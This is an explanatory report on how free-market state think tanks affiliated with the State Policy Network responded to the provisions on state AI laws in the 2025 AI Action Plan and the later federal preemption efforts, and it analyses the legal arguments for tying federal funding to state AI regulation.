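# State free-market think tanks and the state-law provisions of America's AI Action Plan

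## What is the State Policy Network, and what does the AI Action Plan say about state AI laws?

The State Policy Network (SPN) is a US association that supports and connects free-market think tanks working on state policy. "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan," which the White House published on July 23, 2025, makes recommendations to federal agencies and is not a law. Most of the plan concerns federal business such as research, data centers, computer chips and the government's own use of AI. In one short passage on the states, the White House recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award some kinds of funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) look into whether those rules interfere with its work.

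Much of the AI regulation in the United States comes from the states. Congress had passed no law regulating AI as of January 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Lattof, 2026), a briefing by the Colorado legislature's nonpartisan staff. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report from June, described state measures on how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning automated decisions that disadvantage protected groups, has drawn particular attention in Washington. The independent think tanks affiliated with the State Policy Network (SPN) try to influence the legislatures that write such laws.

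### The State Policy Network

The State Policy Network (SPN) began in 1986 as the Madison Group, an informal circle of state think tanks and their supporters named after the Washington hotel where it first met. It became an independent nonprofit in 1992. By SPN's own count, 12 state-focused, free-market think tanks existed at its founding. The network now has 64 affiliates, which cover all 50 states, and more than 100 national partner organizations.

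Think tanks join SPN by invitation. An affiliate must be based in a state or US territory, focus on free-market policy, stay nonpartisan, hold charitable tax status and accept no government funding. SPN offers affiliates grants, coaching, help for new chief executives, training in fundraising and communications, and working groups where staff from different states share their experience. It also helps them build what it calls "Durable Freedom Infrastructure": litigation centers, investigative journalism, leadership academies, voter research and separate political arms that can push for legislation. SPN says that think tanks mainly educate the public and legislators, and that tax law allows charities to do some lobbying as long as it is not a substantial part of their work.

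SPN describes each affiliate as completely independent and says that it does not direct their work, so one affiliate's position on AI does not represent SPN or the other affiliates. SPN could still influence them through the targeted policy grants, issue campaign advice and government affairs coaching it offers. A copy of its policy page saved in March 2026 listed work on fiscal and regulatory matters, school education, and energy and the environment. The page had no heading for AI, although regulatory reform could easily include AI rules.

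Part of SPN's mission is to restore federalism, the division of authority between Washington and the states. Its Center for Practical Federalism trains state officials to guard their authority against federal overreach. When the plan came out in July 2025, an affiliate that disliked state AI regulation therefore had to reconcile its commitment to light regulation with its commitment to keeping Washington out of state decisions.

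### The moratorium

Earlier in 2025, Congress had tried a more direct method, a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their AI regulations. It was initially part of the budget bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The plan followed within weeks, and opponents saw it as another attempt to do the same thing. More than 140 groups, including unions and organizations of artists and educators, wrote to President Trump opposing the plan, according to Route Fifty's *Trump’s AI Action Plan targets states with ‘burdensome’ regulations*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, supported the funding provision and called it consistent with the moratorium, but said Congress would still have to legislate.

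So both camps saw a common aim in the moratorium and the plan, but the two used very different means. The moratorium would have stopped enforcement in every state by statute, whether or not the state wanted federal money. The plan left every state law in force and could affect only states that seek certain federal funds, unless the FCC's inquiry led to something more.

### The plan's passage on state law

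The plan addresses state AI laws near its start, under a heading about removing red tape. That section opens with a statement of principle, followed by five recommended actions, two of which deal with state law. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

In the statement of principle, the White House wrote that the federal government should not let AI-related funding go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". The same sentence says the government should not interfere with "states' rights to pass prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to ...". This is a meaningful concession, because the White House accepts that states may regulate AI and that some of their laws deserve respect. But the plan gives no example of a prudent law or a burdensome one, and it offers no test for telling them apart because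 it doesn't define "unduly restrictive".

The first half is also ambiguous. It could mean that a burdensome rule counts only if it wastes federal money, or that every burdensome rule wastes federal money by its nature. Suppose a state regulates companion chatbots for children, and one of its universities applies for a federal grant to forecast floods with AI. The chatbot law would be irrelevant to the grant on the narrow reading, but could get the application rejected on the broad one.

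The funding provision is the third of the five actions. Under the lead of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets, it covers agencies with "AI-related discretionary funding programs". Discretionary funding is money whose recipients an agency chooses, rather than money distributed by a formula in statute. OMB is to ensure, consistent with applicable law, that these agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they make funding decisions and limit funding if the state's AI rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award".

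The plan no longer uses the word "burdensome" here, and the new test is narrower in one way. An agency that follows the wording must connect the state's rules to the particular award and can't act just because it disapproves of them. But the test is also loose, because it covers rules that "may" hinder an award, and the plan sets no standard of evidence. To "limit" funding could mean reducing a grant or refusing it.

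Several other terms are undefined. A grant for an AI research center is plainly AI-related, but a job-training grant is harder to classify, especially because elsewhere in the plan the White House asked agencies to make AI skills a core objective of education and workforce funding. A state's "regulatory climate" might mean only its enacted AI statutes, or it might include pending bills, enforcement habits and general privacy law. It is also unclear who decides, because OMB leads but the agencies make the awards, and the provision assigns no one to list the states concerned. It sets no deadline and no procedure for a state to contest a finding. A legislator weighing an AI bill in the autumn of 2025 could not have told from this text whether the bill would cost the state any federal funding.

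The plan also calls for the FCC, which regulates communications by wire, radio, satellite and cable, to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its ability to carry out its "obligations and authorities" under the Communications Act of 1934, the statute that created it. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told the press that the plan directed the FCC to review and potentially override state AI laws. The clause calls only for an evaluation, so the mention of an override was a prediction about what might follow. How far the act applies to AI is a separate legal question.

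### The Federal Trade Commission

The last of the five actions concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. The White House called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration and of the agency's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, so that the FTC could change or withdraw any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Two of the other actions are aimed at the states, but this one does not concern state law.

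The FTC acted on that clause on December 22, 2025, when it set aside a 2024 order that banned the company Rytr from offering any service that generates reviews. The original complaint alleged that Rytr's AI writing tool let subscribers generate false product reviews. The FTC found, by a vote of 2 to 0, that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order burdened innovation, contrary to the plan. *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, on the law blog Inside Privacy, called this the first FTC action to implement the plan. President Trump had signed an executive order on state AI laws eleven days earlier. *No More Rytr's Block*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, attributes the review of old cases to the July plan and says the December order adds a different task.

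The FTC's task under the December order does concern the states. The agency had until March 11, 2026, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts, or overrides, state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. It published a proposed policy statement on July 1, again by a vote of 2 to 0, and took comments until July 31.

The law firm Arnold & Porter explains the FTC's reasoning in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). AI companies lead customers to expect outputs meant to be accurate, so a company that secretly steers its system toward another objective deceives them and breaks section 5 of the FTC Act. If a state law requires such steering, for instance to avoid unequal outcomes between groups, the company cannot obey both laws, and federal law overrides the state law. The FTC's main example is Colorado's law, which the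 state has revised since the December order. The FTC thinks the revised version still raises the problem, because a developer could be liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product.

The theory has an obvious gap, because the FTC accepts that a company avoids liability if it tells users truthfully and prominently what its model is designed to do. A developer could therefore comply with Colorado's law and disclose that it does so without deceiving anyone. Arnold & Porter expects states to argue along these lines, and the FTC to reply that such laws still obstruct the purpose of the federal law by making hidden distortion more likely. No court had tested the theory when the firm wrote in late July. The statement was still a proposal when its status was last confirmed, in August 2026.

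### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed the order, number 14365, on December 11, 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated policy is a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. According to the order, states create a patchwork of 50 regimes, push ideological bias into models and regulate beyond their borders. The order gives instructions, mostly with deadlines, where the plan made recommendations. It contains no equivalent of the plan's sentence about prudent state laws.

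The order also changed how federal money might depend on state law. One change applied to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for high-speed internet networks, and the other to discretionary grants in general.

| | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | December 2025 order: BEAD | December 2025 order: other grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | AI-related discretionary funding | BEAD money left over after network construction | Discretionary grants of any kind |
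| Trigger | State AI rules "may hinder" the award's effectiveness | The Commerce Department lists a state's AI law as onerous | A state AI law conflicts with the order's policy |
| Consequence | The agency limits funding | The state loses eligibility, as far as federal law allows | The agency may require the state not to pass such a law, or not to enforce it during the grant |
| Who decides | OMB and each agency | The Commerce Department | Each agency, in consultation with the White House adviser on AI |

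The general grant clause is much wider than the July provision because it can apply to grants unrelated to AI and to state laws that do no harm to the grant. But it only requires agencies to assess their programs and determine whether they may impose such conditions, not to impose them.

The order also gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws. The attorney general met that deadline. *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, by the law firm Baker Botts, cites a CBS News report of the task force's creation dated January 9, 2026. In August the Justice Department sided with Elon Musk's company xAI in its suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude images of people. The department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give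 its views on a case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It is unclear whether the task force was involved. In November, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported on a newer department group with a different job, coordinating the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to publish its list of onerous state laws. After that date, the law firm Proskauer wrote in *What President Trump’s AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* that no such evaluation was public. The delay affects other parts of the order that depend on the list. Within 90 days of the list's publication, the FCC must open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would preempt conflicting state laws. This proceeding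 is a new task, separate from the evaluation in the July plan.

The BEAD restriction depends on the list too. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, was due to send the states a notice by the same March date. On March 6 its head, Arielle Roth, postponed the notice to review comments and hear from state broadband officials again, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). The delay held up about $21 billion, half of a program that StateScoop puts at $42.45 billion. The notice had still not appeared when Community Networks published *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays* that spring. The scope of the threatened restriction was still uncertain, so no state could yet check its own laws against it.

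### Legislation

Only Congress can enact the uniform national standard the administration wants, so the order told two White House advisers to draft a legislative recommendation. It barred them from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the recommendation, not to the task force or the grant conditions.

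The White House released its legislative framework in March 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said on March 20 that the framework protects AI companies rather than people. EPIC (2026) later cited that statement in its comment on the FTC proposal. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

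The House draft is more limited than the moratorium and would last three years instead of ten. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording would seem to leave in place rules about how an employer or a landlord uses AI. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, as Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

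Senate negotiators were working on a broader bargain by September. Their draft would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on Reuters reporting. Both texts were drafts when these reports appeared in June and mid-September.

### The July 2025 funding provision since then

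No agency is known to have refused or reduced a grant to a state under the plan's funding provision. The Rytr decision implemented the plan through its FTC clause and did not involve a state. The BEAD restriction is the most concrete federal threat to state money over AI laws, and it rests on the December order. In a January 2026 briefing for lawmakers, Colorado's legislative staff treated the plan as a statement of how the federal government intended to use its financial influence against "burdensome" state rules. They also passed on a more specific warning about the order from experts at a National Conference of State Legislatures webinar, who said that it creates administrative obstacles for states and that litigation over it is likely.

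## What did the state think tanks say about the plan?

The James Madison Institute in Florida, the Pelican Institute in Louisiana and the Mackinac Center in Michigan all published comments welcoming the AI Action Plan. The State Policy Network's *SPN Directory* of November 2024 lists all three as affiliates. They preferred the plan to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which they associated with heavier government control, but they differed on what the plan meant for state legislatures.

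The disagreement was sharper in Texas, where the governor had signed an AI law a month before the plan came out. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, also an affiliate, had defended that law. Texas Policy Research, a separate group not listed in the directory, had opposed it and wanted the federal government to override state AI laws.

### The plan as a model for state lawmakers

The James Madison Institute responded on July 23, 2025, the day the plan was released. Edward Longe, the head of its technology center, called the plan a "blueprint state lawmakers should follow immediately" (Graddy, 2025, *Statement From The James Madison Institute*). Longe thought that gradually increasing regulation was stifling AI even in Republican states. Turner Loesel, a policy analyst at the institute, added that Congress and state legislators would both need to support the administration's approach.

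The plan contains no model state bill and no list of laws to repeal. In *The AI Blueprint States Can't Afford to Ignore*, published on August 4, 2025, Loesel argued that states should copy the plan's general approach, which is to let companies develop AI without restrictions imposed in advance.

Loesel's argument depends on state legislators following the White House's lead. After Biden's order warned of AI's dangers, legislators in California, Colorado, New York, Virginia and Connecticut introduced sweeping bills, and Loesel hoped that Trump's plan would push states in the opposite direction. The bills did follow the order, but Loesel offers no evidence that the order caused them. Loesel also writes that governors vetoed these bills. Virginia's governor did veto one, but Colorado enacted its bill. Levy reported in June 2026 that governors had vetoed or derailed several of the broader state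 proposals.

Loesel also warned legislators that states with overly burdensome rules for AI developers risked losing AI-related federal funding, much as states in the 1980s risked losing highway money if they kept a lower drinking age. Loesel acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much money was involved. The warning is broader than the funding provision, which concerns only rules that may hinder the particular award, so a reader of the essay could easily conclude that any strict AI law would put grants at risk.

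The Buckeye Institute, SPN's affiliate in Ohio, made a similar argument. In *Positioning Ohio as a National Leader in AI*, Lawson (2025) testified on October 28 about Ohio House Bill 392, which would guarantee a right to use computers, software and AI for lawful purposes and stop local governments from writing their own AI rules. Lawson argued that Ohio and other states could help the United States stay ahead of China by reducing regulatory barriers and adopting "sensible AI safeguards". Lawson linked to the plan in the written testimony but did not name or discuss it, and did not warn of any loss of federal funds.

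The warmest praise came from Louisiana's Pelican Institute. Its *As Goes AI, So Goes the Nation*, written soon after the plan's release, describes the plan as a vindication of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to build and sell a new technology without first getting a regulator's approval, and that government should step in only when a real harm appears. Requiring developers to license or audit an AI system before release would contradict this principle.

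Pelican was open to some oversight. It welcomed the plan's support for regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under close supervision where no suitable rules exist yet, and accepted that such tests might lead to new safeguards. A sandbox is arguably a form of permission, since the company operates on the regulator's terms, but it lets the product reach users before the full rules are written.

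Pelican's comments about its own state concerned energy. The institute thought the plan's infrastructure chapter deserved particular attention in Louisiana because the state produces a great deal of energy and could host data centers, which would bring jobs. The essay does not mention state AI laws or the funding provision, so Pelican's enthusiasm for the plan is not evidence that it wanted federal agencies to withhold grants from states.

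### The plan's demands on the states

The Mackinac Center called the plan promising and an important step in a blog post, but criticized its "lack of attention to state-level AI regulation" and said it did not call for any state-level reforms. How well the plan worked would depend partly on what Michigan and other states did next.

This criticism is half right. The White House did not ask any state to repeal a law or stop passing new ones, but it did address state AI laws through the funding provision and the FCC clause. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025), published the day the plan was released, opened with the possibility that states regulating AI could lose federal money. Tech Policy Press described the plan as attacking state regulation through both provisions. The Mackinac post mentions neither provision, so a Michigan legislator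 who relied on it would not have learned that an AI law might count against the state when it applied for a grant.

The center's underlying concern was that AI products rarely stay within one state, so a company based in a lightly regulated state may have to follow rules made elsewhere, and those rules may favor the other state's own businesses. Grant conditions could hardly solve this, because a state that doesn't need AI-related grants, or is willing to lose them, can keep its rules under the plan, and companies from Michigan would still have to obey them. Only Congress or a court could change that. The center noted in its post that many analysts wanted a moratorium and that Congress was considering reviving the idea, but did not explicitly endorse it.

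None of the three affiliates mentioned the plan's assurance that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws, though the law firm Epstein Becker Green included it in its account of the plan. The omission is surprising given SPN's commitment to federalism, which the James Madison Institute also lists among its ideals. An affiliate could have used the assurance to welcome the plan while defending its own state's freedom to legislate, an argument with an obvious use in Texas.

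### House Bill 149

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bans developing or using AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide, discriminating unlawfully or producing child sexual abuse material. The bans generally apply only when the person responsible intends the harm, and the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The law also creates a state AI council and a sandbox program.

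The first draft went much further, and several SPN affiliates opposed it. A December 2024 coalition letter, hosted by Texas Policy Research (2024), urged Texas legislators to reject the draft because it resembled California's and Colorado's approach. Leaders or staff of seven affiliates signed it, including Longe for the James Madison Institute and Pelican's chief executive, Daniel Erspamer. The signatories feared that compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies and open-source projects, and they recommended Utah's lighter law as a model. The legislature later narrowed the bill, so the letter doesn't show what these affiliates thought of the version that passed.

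The Texas Public Policy Foundation did not sign. A month earlier, it had argued in a paper (2024) that Texas should lead the nation in responsible AI policy. By May 2025, HB 149 and a companion bill on the government's own use of AI were close to passing, and the proposed moratorium threatened both.

In *state AI policy preemption*, a short briefing from that month, the Texas Public Policy Foundation asked Congress for a more tailored moratorium that would spare states trying to follow the Trump administration's lead on AI. The foundation wanted to stop California-style regulation, which in its view demanded impossible safety guarantees before a model's release. But the moratorium as drafted would also have blocked the Texas bills, which the foundation considered a "gold-standard" that other states could copy.

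The foundation did not explain how Congress should decide which states qualified. Agreement with an administration's aims would be hard to write into a statute as a test, and those aims could change with the next president. A test based on a law's content would be easier to apply. For example, Congress could spare laws that punish intentional misuse and block those that require approval or audits in advance. HB 149 would probably pass that test because, under the bill, an unequal effect on a protected group does not by itself prove intent to discriminate.

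The foundation does not seem to have published a response to the plan or to the December 2025 order. The plan's language about prudent laws resembles what the foundation had requested in May, but it was unclear whether federal officials would consider HB 149 prudent. The law firm Goodwin (2025) wrote in its summary of the plan that it would be interesting to see how the government assessed the Texas law under the funding provision.

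### The case against the Texas law

Texas Policy Research thought the federal government should override state laws like HB 149. In *Texas AI Regulation and the Case for Federal Preemption*, published on September 15, 2025, the group said it had recommended opposing the bill unless legislators added strict limits, an expiry date and exemptions for small businesses. It argued that differing state rules raise costs, which large companies can absorb more easily than small ones, and that the strictest states end up setting the standard for everyone.

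The group's most concrete objection was the cost. Texas Policy Research's *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws* cites estimates from the state's Legislative Budget Board of about $24.9 million over the 2026–27 budget period, about $10.2 million a year after that, and 20 new employees. The annual costs include $3 million for the sandbox and related audits and $4 million for outside experts to advise the attorney general.

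Some of this spending pays for the AI council and the sandbox, which the Texas Public Policy Foundation admired as ways to cut red tape and learn from industry. Texas Policy Research saw them as more bureaucracy. Both groups favor small government, but the foundation mainly compared HB 149 with California's proposals, while Texas Policy Research compared it with having no new law.

Texas Policy Research is less convincing when it writes that HB 149 imposes heavy documentation requirements on AI developers and users. The law's chapter on prohibited uses does not require private developers to file routine reports. The attorney general can demand information about a system, including its training data and known limitations, but only after receiving a complaint. Fines can reach $200,000 for a violation that cannot be fixed, and careful companies may keep records in case of a complaint. That is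 still a much lighter burden than regular audits or annual reports.

The cost estimates also don't show that federal preemption is needed. If the council and the new staff are a waste of money, the Texas legislature can abolish them without Congress. The justification for preemption has to be that conflicting state laws harm companies and consumers across the country. The group did make that argument, and it answered the charge of federal overreach by saying that preemption limits government because it stops states from building large bureaucracies.

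Texas Policy Research called the AI Action Plan's deregulation "the right instinct". It praised the plan's support for open-source models, faster permits for data centers and a larger electricity grid. It objected to a separate policy, the administration's interest in taking ownership stakes in Intel and other chipmakers that had received federal subsidies. The group called this "corporate socialism" and thought it undermined the plan's free-market message. Although the article is largely about preemption, its discussion of the plan leaves out the funding provision and the FCC clause.

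Texas Policy Research remained critical of HB 149 after the law took effect. Its *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*, published on March 5, 2026, cited *The AI Terrible Ten*, a national report on bad state AI policies, as support. By the group's own account, though, *The AI Terrible Ten* mentions Texas as part of a broader trend, notes that legislators revised the bill, and highlights examples from Colorado, California and New York.

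### Texas's federal broadband money

Texas officials were worried about losing federal money before the plan appeared. When Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on June 22, 2025, Congress was still considering the moratorium. In a signing message reproduced by the law firm Sidley (2025), Abbott told state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law eventually barred states from enforcing AI rules.

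In November 2025, 16 state senators, nine Republicans and seven Democrats, asked US Senators Ted Cruz and John Cornyn to oppose any federal moratorium. The state senators argued that laws against child sexual abuse material and invasions of privacy do not interfere with legitimate innovation. Texas Policy Research replied that their concerns were real but that HB 149 was a "cautionary example". It supported a temporary federal pause while Congress wrote a national standard.

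The December 2025 order then created a more specific risk. The Texas Tribune reported that the order could bring Texas into conflict with the federal government and threatened the state's money from BEAD, the federal broadband program, which had allotted Texas up to $3.3 billion. The order puts at risk only the part of that allotment left over after construction.

The *Tribune* also reported that the order makes an exception for child safety laws, though it was unclear how this would work. As the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) describes the order, the exception is part of its plans for legislation. It therefore does not clearly protect Texas's broadband money, even though much of the senators' case for HB 149 concerned children. State Senator Angela Paxton, who organized the letter, feared that the order would discourage legislatures from regulating AI regardless of its exceptions.

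### Three positions on state AI laws

The James Madison Institute most clearly supported following the plan, because it wanted states to deregulate voluntarily and accepted federal funding as an incentive. The Buckeye Institute wanted much the same from Ohio but did not invoke the funding provision. Pelican shared the general philosophy without saying what Louisiana should do about its AI laws.

Texas Policy Research wanted Congress to go further and override state laws, and the Mackinac Center leaned that way. The James Madison Institute partly shared this view, since Loesel quoted with approval President Trump's call for a single federal standard. The draft House bill of June 2026 offered these groups part of what they wanted. But it targets only laws on AI development, while Texas's HB 149 regulates both development and use, so the bill might override some of its bans and leave others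 in force.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation was the only one of these think tanks to ask the federal government to protect state laws that regulate AI lightly. It did so two months before the plan was released, and its position could have changed since.

Only three of SPN's 64 affiliates are known to have published direct reactions to the plan, though others may have commented. Groups with technology specialists, such as the James Madison Institute, are probably more likely to publish on AI, so these reactions may not reflect opinion across the network.

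## Do the arguments for tying federal money to state AI laws hold up?

Supporters of the funding provision could make three arguments: the federal government has used grants to change state laws before, differing state rules hold back AI companies, and AI is a national market that individual states should not govern. Each has some force, but they are much better arguments for a law passed by Congress than for conditions that agencies set on their own.

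### The drinking-age precedent

Loesel, of the James Madison Institute, wrote that the federal government had successfully used "similar conditions" on highway money in the 1980s to make states raise the drinking age. Loesel was making the practical point that this kind of pressure works. The comparison also suggests that the pressure is lawful, but the details of the older case matter to that question.

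Congress itself set the drinking-age condition in a 1984 statute, which directed the secretary of transportation to withhold a percentage of highway funds from any state where people under 21 could lawfully buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, challenged the statute and lost in the Supreme Court in 1987. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion, excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole*, held that Congress could use its spending power to encourage a uniform drinking age even if it could not set one directly.

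The Court also limited that power. *Federal Funding Conditions*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, lists the main limits. States must have clear notice of a condition, the condition must relate to the purpose of the money, and the pressure must not become coercion.

The plan gives states less clear notice than the 1984 statute did. A South Dakota legislator knew which drinking age the state had to adopt and what would happen if it didn't. The central objection in Just Security's legal analysis of the plan, *The AI Action Plan and Federalism*, is that a state can't make an informed choice when the White House has left the key terms undefined. An agency could fix much of this problem by announcing, before states apply for a grant, which kinds of law will count against them.

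Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union argued in Tech Policy Press that the plan would attach conditions retroactively to existing funding. The plan directs agencies to consider state rules when they make funding decisions, but it neither requires nor forbids retroactive conditions.

The second test, that a condition must relate to the purpose of the money, is usually easy to pass because, as the National Constitution Center notes, the government can typically describe a grant's purpose broadly enough. In the drinking-age case, Congress had found that differing drinking ages gave young people a reason to drink and drive, and the Court accepted that a uniform age served safe interstate travel, one of the main purposes of highway spending.

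A funding condition might still fail in Just Security's example, where a state loses a federal transportation grant for improving traffic flow because it regulates AI in hiring. But the plan requires a link between a state's rules and the particular award, which would rule this out, so the objection applies to a careless or aggressive reading of the provision rather than to every use of it.

Coercion is the weakest of the three objections. The drinking-age law put 5 percent of a state's highway allotment at risk, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole*, and the Court did not say what share would have been too much. The Court first found a condition coercive in 2012, in *NFIB v. Sebelius*, a case about the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. States that refused the expansion could lose their existing Medicaid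 money as well as the new money. Chief Justice John Roberts called this threat "a gun to the head" in the opinion, excerpted by the UNC School of Government.

The Medicaid money at stake in *NFIB v. Sebelius* came to about 10 percent of an average state's budget. Chief Justice Roberts set no lower threshold for coercion, and few federal programs come close to Medicaid's size, as the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) points out. Nobody has totaled the AI-related discretionary grants that go to states, but they are very unlikely to approach 10 percent of a state's budget unless agencies define "AI-related" broadly enough to cover much of what they spend on schools, broadband and policing.

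The more serious difference from the drinking-age case is that the executive branch, rather than Congress, sets the condition. The Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, and in *Dole* the justices deferred to Congress's judgment about the general welfare. No statute tells agencies to weigh a state's AI rules. Just Security argues that the executive branch cannot add such a condition on its own, especially weeks after the Senate rejected a similar one. The moratorium began as an outright ban on enforcement, but the version the Senate removed was a spending condition, which according to Loesel could have cost states billions in broadband money.

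That vote is politically awkward for the White House, but it matters less legally than Just Security suggests. A failed proposal does not take away powers that agencies already have, and Congress sometimes authorizes agencies to add their own conditions. Whether an agency may consider state AI rules depends on the statute authorizing each grant.

Defenders of the provision can reply that the plan tells agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" and covers only discretionary awards. If a state bans the software that a grant would pay for, the agency has an ordinary reason to fund a different state. A lawyer interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* thought that AI conditions on new funding opportunities would probably survive a state's challenge.

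This is a good defense of a narrow provision, but it weakens the comparison with the drinking-age law. The 1984 law pressured every state with a lower age, regardless of which roads the state was building. A provision that matters only when a state's rules interfere with a particular AI project gives most legislatures little reason to change their laws. Loesel's warning that states with burdensome rules could lose federal money requires a broader reading of the provision than the legal defense allows.

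### The patchwork

The second argument is based on the number of AI-related laws introduced by state and local governments, which Loesel put at more than 1,000 in 2025, up from 635 the year before. These figures are supposed to show that companies face conflicting duties and that Washington should press the states to stop.

But these were bills, and most bills fail. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, cites figures from the tracking service MultiState. States enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025, and only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies. Spiwak's *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws* uses a later MultiState count of more than 1,200 bills and nearly 145 laws, which is about the same proportion.

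Hayden also examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 through 2025. Just 33 of them, or 12 percent, contained rules specifically for developers or for deployers, the businesses and others that use AI. Twelve states passed those 33 laws. The others include many that no AI company would regard as a burden. Forty-three are budget laws, some of which fund things like university degrees in AI or wildfire forecasting, and 82 are about deepfakes.

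The count depends on judgments about which laws bind developers or deployers, and the memo stops before the 2026 legislative sessions. The trend is also less reassuring than the total, because most of the binding laws date from 2025 if MultiState and Hayden classified laws in roughly the same way. A company that sells its product nationwide may also have to follow the rules of all 12 states.

Supporters of preemption have a better reply, that the number of laws hardly matters. Loesel quoted President Trump's remark that under 50 sets of rules "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". Thierer (2025) made the same case to a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. He argued that states can't serve as the laboratories federalists describe, each trying its own policy and learning from the others, when companies everywhere must comply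 with whatever California or New York demands. At the time, almost 50 AI-related bills were pending in California and more than 130 in New York.

This reply is plausible, because a developer will often find it cheaper to build one model that satisfies the strictest state than to build several. But if everyone follows California's rules, companies face one demanding standard instead of 50 conflicting ones, and the complaint becomes that Californians chose it for everybody else.

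Differences between state laws are a real problem when a company cannot comply with two states' laws at once, or must pay to work out how they differ. Thierer's best evidence for the second problem is that state bills define terms such as "high risk" AI and "consequential decision" differently, and some even differ on what counts as artificial intelligence. Hayden found that states have largely the same concerns and saw an emerging consensus that Congress could use as a template. Both can be right, since laws with the same purpose can still have incompatible definitions.

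Some Democratic governors share the worry. Thierer quoted complaints about differing state rules from Jared Polis of Colorado, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York. Polis had signed Colorado's AI law but still wanted Congress to preempt laws like it.

Hayden also favors a version of federal preemption that lets states protect children and consumers more strongly. So there is a fair case for some national rules, but it does little to support the funding provision, which cannot stop a large state from regulating AI if that state is willing to give up the grants.

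### Federalism

Thierer would argue that groups that defend state autonomy can favor federal pressure on the states without contradicting themselves, because AI is interstate commerce. A model built in one state serves customers in all of them, so a state that controls how developers build it also makes decisions for people who cannot vote there. The Constitution gives Congress the lead in removing such barriers to trade, and Congress has long overridden state laws on aviation and railroads.

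Thierer's proposal would leave the states considerable power over AI. Congress would preempt state rules on advanced models and state requirements for bias audits, but states could still punish harmful uses of AI under their general consumer protection and civil rights laws, and would keep control of AI in policing, schools and elections. The Texas Public Policy Foundation sought the same compromise in a different way, by requesting a narrower moratorium that would have spared states that regulated lightly.

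In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) defends a larger role for the states. Hung thinks the original moratorium, which offered no federal rules in return, would have sacrificed one of federalism's main advantages, that states can test different legal responses to a new problem before settling on one. Hung also raises the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to Washington. This argument is less persuasive against a law regulating interstate business, where Congress regularly preempts state law.

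The commerce argument is limited, though, because the Constitution gives the power over commerce to Congress, and Congress has to use it. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, explains that this grant of power does not by itself cancel a state law that affects other states. The Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even when farmers raised them elsewhere. Courts do strike down state laws that discriminate against outsiders, and Thierer notes that they may also strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce substantially outweighs its local benefits. But a judge has to decide this separately for each law.

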